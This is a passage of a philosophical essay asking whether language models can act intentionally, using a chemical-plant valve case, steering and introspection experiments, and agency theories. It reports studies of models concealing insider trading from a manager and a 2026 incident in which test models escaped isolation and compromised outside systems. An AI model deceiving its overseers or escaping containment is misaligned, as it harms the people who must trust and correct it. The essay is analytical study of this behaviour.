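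Requiring immediate causation helps no more here than it did with the climber. If no events may come between the intention and the result, the valve's opening doesn't count as the model's action, but neither does anything the model does when nothing goes wrong. A state in the middle of the network affects the text only through later layers, and the text affects the valve only through the controller. Yashin describes a milder version, which requires only that the cause be an intention to act now, not a plan for later. The model's state can meet this requirement even when the text is garbled, because the garbling happens after it.

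The sensitivity condition classifies this case correctly. If the state had represented turning off a heater, the fault would have garbled that command too, and the valve would still have opened. If it had represented opening the valve a quarter of the way, the valve would still have opened fully.

A small change to the example makes the verdict less clear. Suppose the fault garbles only commands to open the valve, and every other command arrives intact. The valve now opens when the model is in a state that represents opening it and stays shut when the state represents something else. As long as the model never needs the valve partly open, the connection is as sensitive as an undamaged one. It is also reliable, so a theorist like Yashin, who favours tests of reliability, would have trouble excluding it. A causal theorist could accept that this model opens the valve by a strange method, like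 Ginet's person who opens a door by saying "Open sesame!" in her head. That is easier to accept if the fault is permanent than if it lasts for a second, although the sensitivity condition does not distinguish the two cases.

On the guidance view, whether the valve's opening is the model's action depends on what information the model receives. If it receives no further information about the valve after sending the command, it guides nothing from then on. Suppose instead that the controller reports the valve's position every second, that the model would send a new command if the valve opened too far, and that the fault has cleared, so the new command would work. The model is then like Frankfurt's driver, who lets the car coast but is ready to brake. The model did not guide the valve as the valve began to open, but it may be guiding the valve once the first report arrives.

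### What a volitionist would look for

A state that represents opening the valve could be a mere plan, so a volitionist would look for something more. For Moore, this would be a volition, the event that finally carries out the intention. It is hard to find a good candidate in a language model, which produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the network assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and a separate sampling procedure picks one. The last event before the output is therefore a selection that may be partly random, which does not look like an act of will. The earlier events are stages of a single calculation, and none is obviously the point where a plan becomes a volition.

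Ginet's volitions change from moment to moment as a movement unfolds, which resembles the way a language model produces text token by token. But Ginet identifies a volition by how it feels, and nobody knows how to find a feeling by inspecting a network's calculations. Other volitionists think that volitions have no causes, a view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes is in tension with the fact that no events in the brain are entirely uncaused. In a network, everything before the sampling step follows by arithmetic from the input and the network's settings, so there is nowhere for an uncaused volition to occur.

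Even if the model does will the valve to open, it is in the same position as the straining climber. Its willing fails, and something else then opens the valve. A volitionist who wants to deny that the model opened the valve still needs a condition on how the volition is linked to the result, and the sensitivity condition is the obvious one to borrow.

### Defining intention from the outside

Some researchers have tried to say what a system intends without examining its internal states. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. It proposes, roughly, that an agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if some other action would be just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause that outcome too. Suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were sure to get the money anyway,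 he would have no reason to light the fire, so he intends to get the money. If Alice's car were sure to burn anyway, he would still want to light the fire, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

The full definition also covers agents with several reasons and outcomes that depend on luck. It uses the notion of a setting, which is one way that all the chance factors in a situation could turn out. An agent intends to cause outcomes *o* in setting *e* by action *a* if:

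1. there is a set of outcomes *y* that includes *o*, and a set of settings *w* that includes *e*, such that *y* comes about in those settings;
2. if some alternative action *a′* were certain to bring about *y* in the settings *w* too, the agent would do equally well by choosing it;
3. this would stop being true if one left anything out of *y* or *w*.

The set *y* allows for actions done for several reasons together. For example, Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good and save tax, and she would not give for any one of these reasons alone. The set *w* allows for outcomes that sometimes happen by luck. Suppose a spy signals to enemy submarines to lure them into a minefield, but in some settings the signal never arrives and a submarine enters the minefield by chance. The spy does not intentionally cause the submarine to enter in those settings, because it would have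 done so whatever the spy did.

Ward and colleagues formalize the definition with causal diagrams that distinguish chance events, the agent's decisions, and the agent's utility, meaning how good the result is for the agent. They prove that intention, under this definition, corresponds to a pattern of arrows in which the decision can affect the outcome and the outcome can affect the utility.

The definition implies that the model in the plant intended to open the valve by writing its command, because silence would have been just as good if it had also guaranteed that the valve would open. The protection against luck does not apply, because the valve would have stayed shut if the model had written nothing. So the definition identifies the model's aim but does not take into account that the valve opened by the wrong route. Ward and colleagues distinguish the intention with which an agent acts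 from intentional action and define only the former, so this is not a mistake.

They also apply the definition to Chisholm's nephew, whom they call Louis. It implies that he did not intentionally cause his uncle's death, because he did not believe that the pedestrian was his uncle. But suppose that Louis had recognised his uncle, and that his nerves had then made his hands jerk the wheel. We can apply the definition only after the diagram marks whether the jerk was a decision, so the definition assumes an answer to the question that basic deviance raises.

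The definition suggests a practical test, in which an experimenter guarantees that the valve will open by itself and sees whether the model still sends the command. Ward and colleagues give a version of the definition that refers only to behaviour, and prove that it agrees with the version about the agent's beliefs if the agent chooses optimally across a suitable range of changes to its environment. They use the behavioural version to assess the intentions of language models and of systems trained by reward. Later experiments have also changed the internal states of networks, which makes it possible to test how a state causes an output as well as what the model is aiming at.

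### Changing a state and watching the output

We can only imagine what the climber's hand would have done if he had intended something else, but a researcher can run the same text through a language model twice and change one internal state on the second run. For each token, each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can often find a pattern in these numbers that corresponds to a concept such as bread. In one form of steering, they add this pattern to the activations as the network runs and see whether the output changes to match.

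The test is needed because a state can represent something without affecting the output. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) found patterns inside the open model Llama-3.1-70B that closely tracked its entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its predictions about the next token. Steering the model along these patterns hardly changed its entropy. Steering along another pattern, which tracked how surprising the latest token had been, did change it. Similarly, finding a pattern in the plant's model that represents opening the valve would not show that the pattern produced the command.

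Changing the text that the model reads is also not enough. Jia (2026) did this in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, but it shows only that the output depends on the input, not which internal state connects them.

The reasoning that many models write before they answer can influence the answer without determining it, so we cannot assume that it describes what caused the answer, even though it looks like a more accessible cause. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted reasoning in favour of an option that a model normally rejects, and Claude Opus 4.5's final answer moved away from that reasoning in 48.6% of cases. Since they used only questions on which the model's preference was stable, the inserted reasoning probably changed many of the other answers.

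### "Did you mean to say that?"

In the experiment closest to the philosophers' cases, Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic showed Claude models a sentence, such as one about a crooked painting, and asked which word came to mind (*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, 2025). Instead of letting the model answer, he wrote an unrelated word, such as "bread", into its reply. He then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or whether it was an accident. Models typically answered that it was an accident.

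A model could reach this answer by rereading the sentence and working out afresh what it would have said, or by consulting what it had computed before the word appeared. To find out which it did, Lindsey added the concept of bread to the model's activations from the part of the sentence before the inserted word. If the model was consulting those activations, it would now find evidence there that it had been about to say "bread".

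Lindsey obtained the pattern for each word by recording the model's activations when it was asked to talk about that word and subtracting its average activations for 100 other words. He ran the experiment on 50 random pairs of a sentence and a word, at five injection strengths and many layers. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each reply disowned the word. He compared injecting nothing, injecting the concept of the inserted word, and injecting the concept of a different word.

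Planting the matching concept in certain layers a little over halfway through the network made the models less likely to disown the word. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effect. Planting the concept after the inserted word, while the model was reading the question about it, had no similar effect, so the models' answers depended on a state from before the word appeared. When a model did accept the word, it sometimes invented a reason why bread had come to mind.

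This sensitivity test succeeded because the model's answer about the word varied with the planted state. But Lindsey wrote "bread" into the reply, so the planted state did not cause the word itself. In this respect, the experiment is like Chen's example of Jane, who intends to raise her hand when an unrelated spasm raises it. A causal theorist would deny that Jane raised her hand and that the model said "bread". The model still accepted the word as its own, so its acceptance tracks whether the word fits its earlier state, not whether that state produced the word.

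People can make similar mistakes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a 1977 review by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describes many experiments in which people seemed to explain their behaviour by reasons they could not have acted on. Both findings show that an agent's own account is weak evidence about which reasons caused its behaviour, though neither shows that reasons never cause behaviour.

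The planted state also differs from an intention because "bread" is a concept, and a concept has no goal. When Lindsey planted the concept of the ocean in a separate experiment, the model denied noticing anything unusual and said, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept shaped the reply, but the model was not carrying out an intention to mention the ocean, just as a climber whose nervous thoughts make his hands tremble is not carrying out an intention to tremble. A better test of the causal theory would be to plant a goal, such as opening a valve, and check whether the model took whatever steps the goal required. Lindsey suggests extending the method to preferences and to representations of whole statements.

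### Replications and doubts

G. and Lindsey found a related effect in Llama-3.1-70B. They asked it, for example, to think of a food and discuss it, and forced its answer to begin with "haggis". They also asked it to report whether someone had inserted the beginning of its answer. In five subject areas where the model reliably noticed the insertion, the probability that it reported one was between 0.56 and 0.99. They then replaced what the network had stored while reading the question with what it stores when someone asks specifically about haggis. The probability fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth, chemical elements.

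The reverse experiment also worked. When the model had chosen its own topic, G. and Lindsey could replace the stored material with material for a different topic and make the model report an insertion that had not happened. They could do this in all eight areas they tried. The replacement worked even when they made it after the answer was complete, just before the model gave its verdict. The model therefore seems to compare the stored topic with the text when it has to report, rather than keep a running record of what it is doing.

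The same experiments provide some evidence of a state that resembles an intention, in that it settles a question before the output begins. After the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, the model had largely settled on a topic before it produced its first token. In 50 answers to each open question, it chose the same topic far more often than the version without that training did. G. and Lindsey also found that forcing the model onto another topic made its later predictions less certain. They did replace the stored topic, but to test the model's verdicts rather than to see whether its answer would switch topic, which would be a more direct test of the causal theory.

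Critics have concentrated on another of Lindsey's experiments, in which he told the model that he might inject a "thought" and asked whether it noticed one. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time, and the released models never reported noticing one in 100 trials without an injection. *Latent Introspection* (2026) replicated the detection of injections in the open model Qwen-32B, even when the injection was made only in an earlier turn of the conversation. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), another replication in open models, found that the results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, but that some evidence of introspection remained after controls.

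Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that Lindsey's design cannot separate noticing an intervention from noticing that something is odd. They added trials in which the prompt alone pushed a model toward a concept, with no intervention on its activations. Four open models often classified these trials as injections, even when explicitly told to distinguish the two. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models Lindsey used, because outside researchers lack the necessary access to them.

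*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) offers a partial answer by tracing detection in open models to a circuit in which some features respond to the injection and suppress others that would normally produce the answer "No". This rules out the simplest explanation, that injections just push a model toward saying yes, but not the one Singh and colleagues favour, since a circuit for detecting oddities could have the same structure.

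The dispute about introspection matters little for the causal theory. People can act without reflecting on their states, and an output could respond to an intention in the right way even if the model had no access to that intention. The dispute does matter to volitionists who rely on an agent's sense of acting. If models can report that something is unusual without knowing what caused it, their reports that they meant to do something are poor evidence of anything like an act of will.

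### Steering as a second agent's intervention

Steering resembles the cases in which a neuroscientist intervenes in somebody's brain. Suppose a researcher at the plant can read the model's states. When she sees the state that represents opening the valve, she blocks its normal effects and steers the network so that it writes the correct command. This causal chain is heteromesial because it runs from the model's intention to its output through the researcher's intentional action. The output meets the sensitivity condition, because she would have matched whatever state she saw. But she controls what the model writes, so Peacocke, Bishop and Buckareff would all deny that the command is the model's own intentional action.

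More often, researchers plant a state that the model did not already have. Suppose the model has no goal concerning the valve until the researcher plants one, and everything then runs normally. The model writes the command, the controller accepts it and the valve opens. This chain does not start with an intention of the model's, so it is not heteromesial in Bishop's sense. The sensitivity condition cannot exclude it either, because that condition concerns only what happens once the state exists. Buckareff could still object if the model was already working out what to do about the valve. The chain would then run from the model's intention to settle the matter, through the researcher, to a decision the researcher had chosen, as in the case of Professor Plum.

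Volitionists disagree here too. On Ginet's view, the command is an action if the model's willing has the right felt quality, whoever induced it. A causal volitionist has to decide whether a volition can execute a planted goal. Magill's "quasi-acting" would fit a model that already had some tendency to open the valve, which the researcher only strengthened.

It seems best to judge the decision and the command separately, as with Plum. The model did not arrive at its goal by its own reasoning, but the goal led to the command in the normal way. If the model can act at all, it can act on a planted goal, although the researcher may deserve the blame for what follows.

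Buckareff limits his argument to direct manipulation, in which a second agent intervenes in a process to guarantee a particular outcome. If having someone else's intentions among its causes always prevented an output from being an action, no trained model could act, because developers give a model whatever goals it has by training it. Unlike direct manipulation, training happens before the process that produces the output and is usually not aimed at one particular output.

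Steering cannot be distinguished from training by what it adds to the network. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a fixed pattern, learned through training, that made a model much better at detecting injected concepts when added to its activations. A researcher could add the same pattern by hand, and the network would compute exactly the same thing. If steering prevents action and training does not, the reason has to be when someone intervenes and what they are trying to achieve.

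The engineers' default is another kind of intervention by proxy. Buckareff thinks that a fail-safe device can make a chain heteromesial if its designer programmed it to carry out an agent's intentions when they match the designer's own. This helps with the version of the valve case in which the fault garbles only commands to open the valve. The sensitivity condition allowed that the model might open the valve, but the controller opens it because of what the engineers decided about unreadable commands. The engineers also designed the controller to obey readable commands, but it would be absurd to conclude that the model never opens a valve, because a controller that obeys a command passes on the model's choice, whereas the default replaces it with the engineers' choice. However, the default was not meant to carry out the model's intentions, so Buckareff's example supports only by analogy the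 verdict that the model does not open the valve in this case.

These verdicts create a difficulty for the sensitivity test, because researchers have to steer a model to find out whether its outputs respond to its states, and on some views steering prevents the resulting output from being an action. The test can still be useful, since its purpose is to learn about runs in which nobody interferes, just as a doctor who taps a patient's knee learns something about how the leg works when the patient walks. But this inference requires the planted state to resemble one that the model would form by itself. Lindsey warns that models never encounter injection in training, and that his patterns may carry meanings besides the intended one. At high strengths, they also produce garbled text. An output that follows a planted goal is therefore good evidence about the model's ordinary behaviour only if researchers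 can show that the model forms a similar state when nobody is steering it, and that removing that state changes what the model does.

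## Is there an agent behind an AI system's outputs?

Suppose that nothing goes wrong at the chemical plant. The language model forms a state that represents opening the valve, the state leads it to write the command, the controller obeys, and the valve opens. If the state is an intention, the causal theory implies that the model opened the valve. Many people would reply that the model did nothing, because it only computes. Their argument goes like this:

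1. Computations cause a model's output, and earlier computations cause those computations.
2. A computation is something that happens, not something that anybody does.
3. A series of happenings, each causing the next, never amounts to somebody doing something.
4. Therefore the model does nothing.

This is the disappearing agent objection on its activity reading. Melden raised the same objection about people, and it does not depend on computers. If we replace "computation" with "firing of neurons", the argument implies that nobody has ever raised an arm. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018) discusses the objection alongside the worry that brain chemistry has already determined our decisions. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), the philosopher Christian List quotes Daniel Dennett's description of a person as roughly a hundred trillion cells, each a mindless mechanism, with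 no extra ingredient. List infers that if people can have free will, being made of mechanical parts does not by itself prevent an AI system from having it too.

Causal theorists reject the third step because they hold that a series of happenings amounts to somebody doing something if an intention causes a movement in the right way. The step applies to happenings of any kind, so a causal theorist who rejects it for people cannot use it against machines. Hornsby would instead reply that a description of neurons leaves out a human being who was there all along, and she could add that a description of a model's calculations leaves out nobody. Either way, a sceptic who thinks that people act needs a further premise about what people have and machines lack.

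List also explains why the underlying calculations may be the wrong cause to cite. In his example, his arm goes up in a committee because he intends to vote yes, and it would still have gone up if his neurons had fired in a slightly different pattern. Similarly, the state that represents opening the valve may explain the model's command better than its individual activations do.

This reasoning might imply that very simple devices are agents. List denies that a chess program has free will, because although we could describe it as choosing the move that scores highest, we can explain it just as well as a rule that takes each position to the next. He would ascribe free will only where explaining a system as a choosing agent is clearly better than the alternatives, as it may be for a system too complex to explain in any other way. A critic might object that a model would then stop being an agent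 as soon as researchers understood its circuits. List can answer that the need for such explanations is evidence of agency, not what agency consists in, so understanding the circuits would change our evidence without changing the model.

### What a sceptic could add

Keshet (2026) adds in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that moral responsibility requires an agent who can make commitments, which in turn requires states that mean something to the agent itself. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, but it has not made a mistake. Someone who sees a dog in the yard and thinks "there is a dog" can be mistaken, because the thought is about a dog whether or not anyone else interprets it. Keshet holds that language models are like the thermometer because they learn statistical relations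 among tokens and have no access to the things the tokens stand for.

Functionalists think that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, so they will ask why a model's states could not play the role of beliefs. Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs does not make a system's states meaningful to it. But functionalists also care about the causes and effects of internal states, so this answers only a crude version of their view. If Keshet thinks that no causal role is enough, he needs to explain what makes brain states meaningful to a person, and he deliberately stays neutral about that. If the answer is contact with the world, a model that reads a plant's sensors has some, though Keshet argues that models with access to images and sound still rely mostly on text.

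Keshet's title refers to the random step that selects each token. He is right that randomness does not turn a calculation into a choice, but it does not prevent one either. In Benjamin Libet's experiments, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people moved whenever they felt the urge to. According to a model that Schurger and colleagues tested in 2012, random fluctuations in the brain determined when they moved, because they had no reason to prefer one moment to another. Few people would conclude that the participants did not move their own hands.

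Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meanings only if certain kinds of intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have the right kinds. They accept that people can still learn true things from the outputs. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about belief and desire, finding that almost all the theories it surveys suggest that language agents (systems built around a language model) can have both. On one popular theory, to want something is to be disposed to behave and think in certain ways. Some versions also include dispositions to have conscious experiences, which are much harder to attribute to a machine.

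Another possible premise is that only living things act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barandiaran and colleagues proposed in 2009 that even minimal agency requires a system to maintain itself by metabolism, which bacteria do and artificial systems do not. But this account was meant to cover organisms that have no beliefs or intentions. It would be strange to use it to deny that a system with beliefs and intentions acts on them, unless metabolism helps explain intentional action in some way that nobody has yet identified.

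### Would a volition settle it?

Causal volitionism defines a volition by its function, so a machine could in principle have one. It would need an event that carries out its more general intentions by triggering the simplest operations it can perform. Selecting a token is a poor candidate for such an event, but larger systems have better ones. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) discusses Coscientist, a system in which the language model GPT-4 controlled a web search, a document reader, a program for running code and the equipment of a chemistry laboratory. When a researcher asked for a certain reaction, the model wrote a line beginning with "GOOGLE" to search for suitable conditions. This line came after the model's plan and started a simple operation, so it had much of the function that Moore gave to volitions.

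The line GPT-4 writes counts as an inner event only if the agent is the whole of Coscientist, since for GPT-4 alone it is an output. List's view supports treating the larger system as the agent, because he attributes free will to the system that a computer implements rather than to the computer, just as we attribute it to a person rather than to a brain. A causal volitionist who accepts this may find a volition in Coscientist but not in GPT-4.

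On Ginet's version of volitionism, an event is a volition only if it has the felt quality of willing, so a system cannot qualify as an agent through its organisation alone. Whether a machine acts depends on whether it is conscious and on what its experience is like. List points out that a passive "experience machine" might be conscious and control nothing. He also mentions philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that behave exactly as we do but feel nothing. On Ginet's theory, a zombie that deliberates and then drives to work has done nothing. Ginet can accept this, but his theory then needs strong support from experience. Nobody can yet tell whether a model has any experience, and one that learned to write from human authors would describe willing fluently either way.

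Ordinary opinion gives Ginet's view some support. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a critique of List, cites a 2015 study by Shepherd in which people ascribed free will to robots only if they assumed that the robots were conscious. This is evidence about the ordinary concept of free will, but weaker evidence about action, since people readily say that a sleepwalker opened a door.

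Lowe's theory requires volitions that have no cause, which excludes any system whose states all have sufficient physical causes. In a language model, only the selection of a token could lack such a cause. An engineer could use radioactive decay to select each token, so that nothing determined which one came next. Lowe would still not call the selection an act of will, because he denies that free choices have definite chances, and a language model calculates a definite chance for every token.

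The same requirement puts human volitions in doubt. If every event in the brain has either a sufficient physical cause or a definite chance of happening, no event in the brain is a volition. Lowe answers that a decision is not a neural event, since a person's arm would have gone up even if slightly different neurons had fired. But the valve would also have opened if the model's activations had been slightly different, as long as they still represented opening it. If Lowe's reasoning shows that a person's decision is more than neurons firing, it seems to show that the model's decision is more than its activations. Then inspecting the circuits could not prove that the model lacks an uncaused will. If the reasoning fails, Lowe loses his defence of an uncaused will in people.

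### A motive that nobody can disown

Velleman thought agency required more than activity. *Agency and Alienation* quotes his description of the problem as finding "an agent at work amid the workings of the mind". He proposed that the desire to act in accordance with reasons plays the agent's role, and he thought nobody could disown that desire. Since he defined it by what it does, a trained model could have it.

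Reasoned prose would not be good evidence that a model has Velleman's motive, the desire to act in accordance with reasons. Keshet observes that a model may assert in one context that people ought to keep their promises, and in another justify breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two. If the model had the motive, such a conflict should affect its decisions even when nobody asks about it. Researchers could look for an internal state that is active whenever the model compares options and that strengthens whichever option has better support. Reversing the evidence should reverse which option the state favours. If they suppressed the state, the model should keep pursuing particular goals but stop weighing them against each other.

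They would also have to test whether the model could disown the motive. Getting it to write "I reject reason" would not show that it could, because disowning a motive means ceasing to give it weight. A better test would be to try to argue the model out of responding to reasons. If good arguments succeeded more often than bad ones, the motive would still be influencing the model as it gave the motive up. Even then, Baril's objection would apply, because a person can rely on a desire and still be alienated from it.

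The larger obstacle is that a model can play many characters. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which criticises the way researchers interpret studies of AI scheming, notes that models do not have a single identity. Suppose a state guides the model when it plays a careful engineer but vanishes when the prompt asks for a reckless one. The motive then seems to belong to the character. Human actors play reckless people too, but they keep using their own judgement about how to play them. Evidence for Velleman's motive in a model would have to show a way of weighing reasons that persists while the characters change. The experiments that planted words and topics in models did not test for this.

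### Does the objective belong to the system?

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (September 2026), Yakov Shkolnikov begins with a machine that tosses two coins. One toss decides whether it announces that it will trade on inside information, and the other whether it announces that it will admit this. A quarter of the time it announces that it will make the trade and hide it, but no part of it aims to mislead anyone. Shkolnikov wanted to know when a language model's deceptive output reflects more than this kind of coincidence. He measured how strongly two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, favoured an answer before random sampling selected one.

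Shkolnikov first tested whether a model's later report came from an earlier choice. The prompt listed ten numbered options and told the models to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point and was therefore in the same state, so no run could contain a choice that the others lacked. When he then asked which option the model had chosen, the answers were spread over all ten. When the prompt stated the secret choice, the models gave that option a probability of about 99.9%. The models could keep a secret choice, but telling them to make one had not produced one. An observer who saw only the answer might have wrongly concluded that the model had formed an intention.

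The next experiment separated the model's preference from the selected output. The models answered questions about an equipment log. When the sampling procedure left the false answer available, about one sampled answer in five was false, even though the model favoured the true one. In such cases, the final sampling step goes against the preference that a causal theorist would want to identify as the cause of the output.

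Other results did suggest that whether the listener already knows the truth can matter for deception. In a simulated trading firm, a system called Alpha bought shares after a tip about a secret merger, then had to answer when a manager, Amy, asked about it. With no money at stake in the answer, Gemma's preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher when Amy did not already know about it, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. The effect depended heavily on the question's wording. For Gemma, it was 59 points with positively phrased questions and 8 with negatively phrased ones.

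The models did not pursue the goal in the prompt as an agent would. Telling Alpha to maximise returns made concealment more likely when it protected the firm's gains, as one would expect, but also slightly more likely when it would forfeit them. Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory, because the models did not reliably register the payoffs. If the finding holds up, the instruction changed the output without working as a goal, much as the climber's wish caused his grip to loosen without guiding the movement.

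Finally, he compared a prompt that gave an objective and a motive for concealment with one that also described the tactic of hiding the source. Adding the tactic raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. So the objective and circumstances alone led the models to the tactic less strongly than an explicit description did.

Shkolnikov defines agency as "behavior driven by an objective belonging to the system itself". He concludes that none of the experimental designs he tested shows agency, because in every case the prompt, the training data or the surrounding software could have supplied the objective. As far as he knows, no existing experiment on deception shows it either.

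Shkolnikov compares his definition to Davidson's distinction between a reason that merely makes sense of an action and the reason that caused it. But Davidson's distinction concerns whether a reason caused the action, not where the reason came from. If an advertisement gave Larry his wish for a haircut, he still went to the barber because of that wish. Shkolnikov's experiments on Amy's knowledge and Alpha's returns bear on what caused an action, but his conclusion is about where a system's objectives come from. If an objective belongs to a system only when nothing outside supplied it, people don't have their own objectives either, since genes and upbringing supply theirs.

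Elsewhere he describes agency in a way that avoids this problem, as a persistent objective that survives changes in prompting and testing conditions. That is a better test because it measures how firmly a goal is established in the system, whatever its source. A researcher could apply it by removing the prompt and the surrounding software and checking whether the goal still organises what the model does. Shkolnikov warns that persistence alone is not enough, since a model with no objective also keeps producing text until it happens to produce the token that ends it.

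### Agents with histories

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil accept that an agent's first goals can come from outside. They say that every autonomous system gets its first goals from a designer, whether a programmer or, metaphorically, nature. An agent differs from other autonomous systems in that it goes on to form new goals. For example, a capuchin monkey that learns from its companions to crack food open with a stone may start trying to crack open other things it finds.

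On van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's account, three things always influence what an agent does and which goals it forms: its accessible history (what it has individually learned and achieved), its adaptive repertoire of ways to act, and its environment. What the agent does also changes all three. Knowing about cats therefore lets us predict roughly, but not exactly, what a cat will do, because each cat has had its own life. Like Hornsby, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil look at an agent's place in its world instead of searching for the agent among its inner workings. They deliberately leave out consciousness and life to avoid excluding machines from the start.

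Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil judged that the language models of 2023 and early 2024 were not yet agents. Coscientist had tools and a real laboratory, but it could not add to its tools and kept no memory of an experiment once it ended. By contrast, each character in a simulated town built by Park and colleagues in 2023 stored its experiences, summarised them from time to time, and used them to plan its day. After researchers prompted one character to organise a Valentine's party, she invited nine others, three of whom invited more, and those who accepted changed their plans. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil thought that these characters might be genuine agents within the simulation, and that a system with such a memory, real tools and the ability to make new ones should count as a potential agent in the real world. They expected that systems meeting their conditions might exist by the time their paper appeared,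 so their judgement of the models of that time is weak evidence about later ones.

Memory makes an AI system an individual, with something that could count as its own past. Bratman's self-governing policies would also require memory, since a policy can represent an agent's standpoint over time only if the agent retains it. But memory does not overcome the activity objection, because storing a record is as much a happening as any other computation.

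Other recent writers doubt that a single threshold separates agents from non-agents. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung (2025) gives each system a profile based on its goal-directedness, autonomy, direct effects on the world, long-term planning and ability to act for reasons. In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), Chai and Railton propose seven capacities that come in degrees, including representing the environment, learning from unexpected results and working without outside control. A sponge larva that swims toward light and a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room both score low, but Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that they are agents of a kind. They observe that people still set most of the goals of AI systems, but that agency doesn't require this, since natural agents revise their own final goals.

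A profile that scores an AI system on features of agency, including acting for a reason, describes the system in more detail than a verdict of "agent" or "not an agent". It does not settle the dispute between causal theorists and volitionists, because they disagree about what acting for a reason is, and giving a system a high score for it assumes an answer. Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, divides the literature into sceptics and believers, and finds no systematic discussion there of whether artificial systems can act.

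### Whose output is it?

Suppose an operator tells the model to keep the pressure down, the model opens the valve, and escaping steam injures a worker. If the model cannot act, it is a tool, and we can only ask whether the operator used it carelessly or the developer built it carelessly. Keshet concludes that responsibility stays with designers, deployers, users and institutions. Ginet's theory implies the same if the model is not conscious.

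If the model can act, as the causal theory allows, it opened the valve and the operator had it do so. The chain from the operator's intention to the valve runs through another agent's action, as when a manager gives an instruction to an employee. The operator may still be to blame, as someone who hires a burglar is to blame for the burglary. But if the instruction was reasonable and the model chose a reckless way to carry it out, the recklessness was not the operator's.

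A model that acts freely is not necessarily to blame for what it does. List separates free will from moral responsibility, which also requires a capacity for moral thought. Great apes probably have free will in his sense, but we do not hold them morally responsible. So a company could not excuse itself by showing that its model acted freely. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* lists "algorithmic responsibility evasion" among its topics, which is a real danger if courts or customers take "the model did it" to mean that nobody else did anything wrong.

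Lowe's theory changes little in practice. If his requirement excludes machines because physical causes are sufficient for everything they do, it also excludes human operators if the same is true of brains. It would then give us no reason to treat the operator's part differently from the model's.

Velleman's test affects what we can infer from an output. If the model opened the valve because the prompt cast it as a reckless engineer, with no motive of its own behind the role, we learn little about what it would do in another role. If it acted on a motive that persists across roles, the developer cannot fix the problem by rewriting the prompt.

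Shkolnikov's concern with origins is most useful here because it helps identify who can correct the fault. If the behaviour stops when the operator's instruction changes, the instruction supplied the goal. If it stops when engineers remove the software that keeps calling the model and checking its work, the deployer supplied the goal. If it continues after both changes, the most likely source is training, which the developer controls. Shkolnikov applies this reasoning to a 2026 incident in which models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their intended isolation and compromised other organisations' systems. The prompt had set the task, and the surrounding software kept the models working on it. He calls the incident strong evidence of what the models can do and of the risk of losing control of them, but not of malicious agency.

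The plant needs a way to shut the valve whichever verdict is right. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil distinguish relying on a machine, which we do with fail-safes in place, from trusting an agent, which we can leave to act without them. Before removing the fail-safe, the plant's managers would need evidence that the model's concern for safety is a goal that persists when the prompt changes and controls the commands the model writes.
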